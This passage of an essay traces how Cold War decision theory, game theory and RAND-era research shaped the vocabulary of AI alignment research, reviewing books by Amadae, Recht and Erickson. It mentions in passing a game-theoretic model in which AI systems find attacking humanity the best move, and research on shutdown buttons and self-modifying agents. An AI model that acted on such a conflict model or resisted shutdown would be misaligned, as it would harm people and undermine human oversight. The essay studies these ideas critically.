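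Amadae's case about conflict rests on deterrence. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing by retaliating, so its threat to retaliate is not credible. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar puzzle. Someone offers you a million dollars if you sincerely intend today to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make you ill for a day. You would be paid before you had to drink it, so you would then have no reason to drink it, and since you know this, it is hard to see how you could intend to. According to Amadae, strategists who reasoned this way concluded that the United States could make its threats credible only by preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

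But that conclusion depends on the payoffs. Amadae presents the fear of surprise attack as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather defeat an unprepared rival than live in peace. In Schelling's version, neither side wants a war, and both wait if each expects the other to wait. Amadae also grants that Schelling and some other experts in game theory favored gradual arms reductions, so the theory did not commit its users to one policy. Salib and Goldstein's result for a game between humanity and AI systems also depends on the payoffs. They chose payoffs that make attacking the best move, and someone who doubts the result should begin by questioning that choice.

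### Recht on wartime mathematics

*The Irrational Decision* (Recht, 2026) gives computers, rather than nuclear strategy, the central role. Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, argues that mathematicians who wanted computers to act as ideal rational agents adopted a peculiar definition of rationality that treats every decision as a statistical question of risk. The book follows this idea through optimization, game theory, clinical trials and machine learning.

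One early case is the search for the cheapest diet that would keep an American healthy. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* gives the answer as flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans, for less than $40 a year. This diet solved the problem as stated, but the problem didn't account for whether anyone would want to eat the food.

Recht thinks such methods work well when people agree on a goal, can measure it, and expect it to stay the same. Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* illustrates their limits with a town that can afford either a playground or a fire station, and quotes Recht's remark that "we can't optimize a trade-off." Strictly speaking, we can once someone has chosen the weights, as in Harsanyi's sum of utilities, but the townspeople disagree about what those weights should be.

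Recht also argues that contests between people and machines favor the machines, because whoever runs the contest has to define success and collect data, which is most of what an engineer needs to build a machine that succeeds. This is a good reason not to generalize from test scores to everything people do, but it doesn't show that machines will fail at tasks nobody has measured.

Back of Mind's review *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be* points to a feedback loop in Recht's history. Engineers used optimization algorithms to design faster chips, which could then run more demanding algorithms. The review describes the belief that AI will build ever better AI as an understandable extrapolation from this loop. Omohundro's starting point, a machine that improves itself, could therefore have come from the computer industry's experience rather than from nuclear strategy.

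Kun (2026) agrees with Recht's *The Irrational Decision* that people overuse mathematical rationality, but thinks computing is "a sideshow" in the book because the failures it describes, such as inflexible medical rules, could have happened with pencil and paper. Kun also finds no evidence in the book of a direct link between the computing enthusiasts of the 1960s and the behavioral economists and medical boards it criticizes. In *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*, Rushton was at first unsure why the book covers clinical trials, but decided that the question of when prediction helps ties it together.

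Kun, who works on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run, uses them to show that a clear goal is not always enough to make optimization practical. Speed and memory use are easy to measure, but compilers make most of their choices by rules of thumb because optimizing a whole program would take too long. Simon made much the same point about chess.

The evidence of influence is better within machine learning. Cho, in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*, writes that after years of training models to optimize a measurable objective, he began to think about his own decisions in the same way. One researcher's experience does not fill the gap Kun found, but it shows how a technical habit can spread beyond its original use.

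### Older and civilian sources

Much of the theory is older than the Cold War. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed judging gambles by their average utility, and suggested that going from 100 ducats to 200 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. In 1926 Ramsey sketched how to derive probabilities and utilities from choices, and in 1927 Thurstone proposed a model of noisy comparisons. Erickson and colleagues reply that such forerunners fit together only in retrospect, and that Bernoulli's theory had little to do with mechanical calculation. Their reply is a fair defense of their claim about algorithms, but the formula for expected utility still comes from Bernoulli.

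Game theory also began in Europe. Damiani, in *Theory of Games and Formal Political Theory*, traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess, von Neumann's 1928 theorem and debates about social science in Vienna between the wars. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book deals with games among three or more players, who can make agreements and form coalitions. This is hard to reconcile with Amadae's view that game theory recognizes only individual competition as rational. Economists largely neglected the theory until the 1980s, while the political scientist William Riker applied its account of coalitions to politics.

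But the military quickly took an interest. Weintraub describes a 1945 study of aerial warfare by the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had directed a wartime panel of applied mathematicians. Weaver wanted a single index, which he called "military worth," of what an operation gained and lost, and he referred his readers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's discussion of utility. RAND was organized like Weaver's panel.

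Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015) presents game theory as a flexible language that different groups used for their own purposes. Anatol Rapoport used it to study conflict resolution at the University of Michigan in the 1950s and 1960s, and some of the theorists there helped start the protests against the Vietnam War. Biologists took up game theory in the 1970s to explain why animals often hold back in fights.

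The biologists' version doesn't require the players to reason. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 2 units of reproductive success, and an animal that loses a fight loses 4 units. Some animals always fight, and the others retreat from a fighter and share with each other. Two fighters each have an even chance of winning, so they average −1. A fighter takes all 2 units from an animal that retreats, and two animals that share get 1 each. If half the population fights, a fighter averages ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½, and a non-fighter averages ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. If fighters become more common, they do worse than non-fighters, so natural selection brings the population back to an even split, which is an equilibrium. Training could likewise produce equilibrium behavior in AI systems that do not reason about each other.

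Even American economics had more than one tradition. *A Tale of Two Rationalities* (Foka-Kavalieraki, 2025) distinguishes the axiomatic approach of Princeton and RAND, which treated decision-making as a problem of control, from the approach of Milton Friedman and Gary Becker at Chicago, who judged a theory by how well it predicted people's choices. In 1963, the Chicago economist Ronald Coase wrote a report for RAND proposing that the government auction radio frequencies, and RAND suppressed it for about three decades.

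Foka-Kavalieraki goes too far in denying any connection between the traditions. Friedman regularly attended seminars at the Cowles Commission and wrote about expected utility with Savage, whose axioms are central to the other tradition. The distinction is still useful for alignment because the coherence argument is clearly axiomatic, and a Chicago economist would ask what it predicts. Becker's approach also has a weakness. He let the utility function include anything a person values, from altruism to spite, and a theory with enough freedom of this kind can fit any behavior, as Shah showed with the twitching robot.

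These histories can suggest which assumptions to check, since a theory built for one purpose may depend on an assumption that holds only for that purpose. They can't show that an idea is false. Bellman's equation is equally valid for a bomber and for a factory machine, and computers have checked von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

### Three kinds of evidence

The claim that the Cold War shaped alignment research requires evidence that it shaped an idea and that alignment researchers got the idea from Cold War work. Similarity of form is the weakest evidence, because people often reach the same idea independently. Shared people and funding show that influence was possible. A direct citation shows that a writer knew the earlier work, but writers also look for distinguished predecessors after developing their ideas. In 1971, for example, while collecting material for a history of game theory,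 Morgenstern asked a colleague for the source of a Leibniz quotation about settling arguments by calculation.

| Term | Direct citation | Shared people and money | Similarity of form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximizer | Omohundro cites von Neumann and Savage | RAND, Cowles and the Navy supported work on the axioms | Same theorem |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning researchers cite dynamic programming | RAND and the Navy supported Bellman | Same definition, but training finds the rule |
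| Equilibrium | Work on conflict between AI systems draws on Nash and Schelling | The Navy supported the Princeton seminar that included Nash | Same definition |
| Preference aggregation | Critics of RLHF cite Arrow | Arrow proved his theorem at RAND | Reward models act like voting rules, but their formula has another source |

The Cold War explanation is strongest for the term "utility maximizer," though the expected utility theorem behind it appeared before the Cold War began. Researchers at RAND and Cowles clarified the theorem's axioms and helped make it the standard theory, but it was Omohundro who predicted that machines would rebuild themselves to satisfy those axioms.

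The term "policy" came from RAND, but it implies nothing about conflict. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* describes how the military's need for methods that could run on the computers of the time encouraged researchers to model agents as collections of decision rules. That history fits Bellman's "policy" much better than Amadae's account of deterrence does.

Military funding is a misleading guide to the origin of "equilibrium." The Office of Naval Research funded Albert Tucker's seminar at Princeton, where Nash and other young game theorists met. But as Weintraub recounts from Erickson's book, Nash's plan to turn every cooperative game into a noncooperative one did not suit military planners, who wanted to understand power and trust between real players. Nash moved those questions into the talks before the game.

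"Preference aggregation" has two separate histories. Arrow began with Helmer's question about the Soviet Union, and researchers who criticize RLHF borrowed his theorem deliberately. The training method itself uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which came from statistics and psychology. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that RLHF can act as a Borda count in 2023, six years after its modern form appeared. Developers had therefore been using something close to a voting rule that they had not taken from voting theory.

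### Why the terms caught on in alignment research

Most of these histories concern economists, strategists and policymakers, so the best evidence about the alignment community is what its members wrote and cited. Judging by their papers, the terms reached the community by at least two routes, one of which was ordinary training in AI. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook and later worked on the assistance game and the off-switch game at Berkeley. The papers on these games use terms from an AI course, such as states, rewards and policies, and a reader could follow them without knowing about RAND.

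The other route was through decision theory itself. Yudkowsky and other contributors to online forums cited Savage, Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem, which few engineers need to build a working system. Much of this discussion took place around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People in a small community who read the same work can also make the same mistakes. Thornley traced the missing step in the coherence argument to a 2007 paper, and his critique did not appear until 2023. Many people had apparently relied on summaries of the theorems.

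Programmable Mutter places this interest in a wider culture that combines Bayesian reasoning with poker, betting and cryptocurrency, and whose members often cheer for AI because they expect computers to make better decisions than people. This description only partly fits Yudkowsky, who also has a high opinion of what machines could do but used expected utility to argue that they would be dangerous.

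Alignment researchers also had few alternatives to theory. When Omohundro made his argument in 2007, and when Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown button in 2015, nobody had a general-purpose AI agent to experiment on. A theorem about all agents that meet certain conditions was one of the few ways to reach a definite conclusion about a machine that did not exist. RAND's analysts had been in a similar position, since no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. These similar circumstances may explain more of the shared vocabulary than any shared view of human nature does.

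Alignment researchers could also have described machines using satisficing or Aumann's incomplete preferences, which dated from the 1950s and 1960s. Earlier funding probably influenced their choice of expected utility. Decades of funded research had given it more theorems, textbooks and worked examples than its rivals, so it was the easiest place to start.

Experiments have since made the alternatives easier to try. By 2026, researchers were training language models towards the kind of incomplete preferences that Thornley had first defended in theoretical work.
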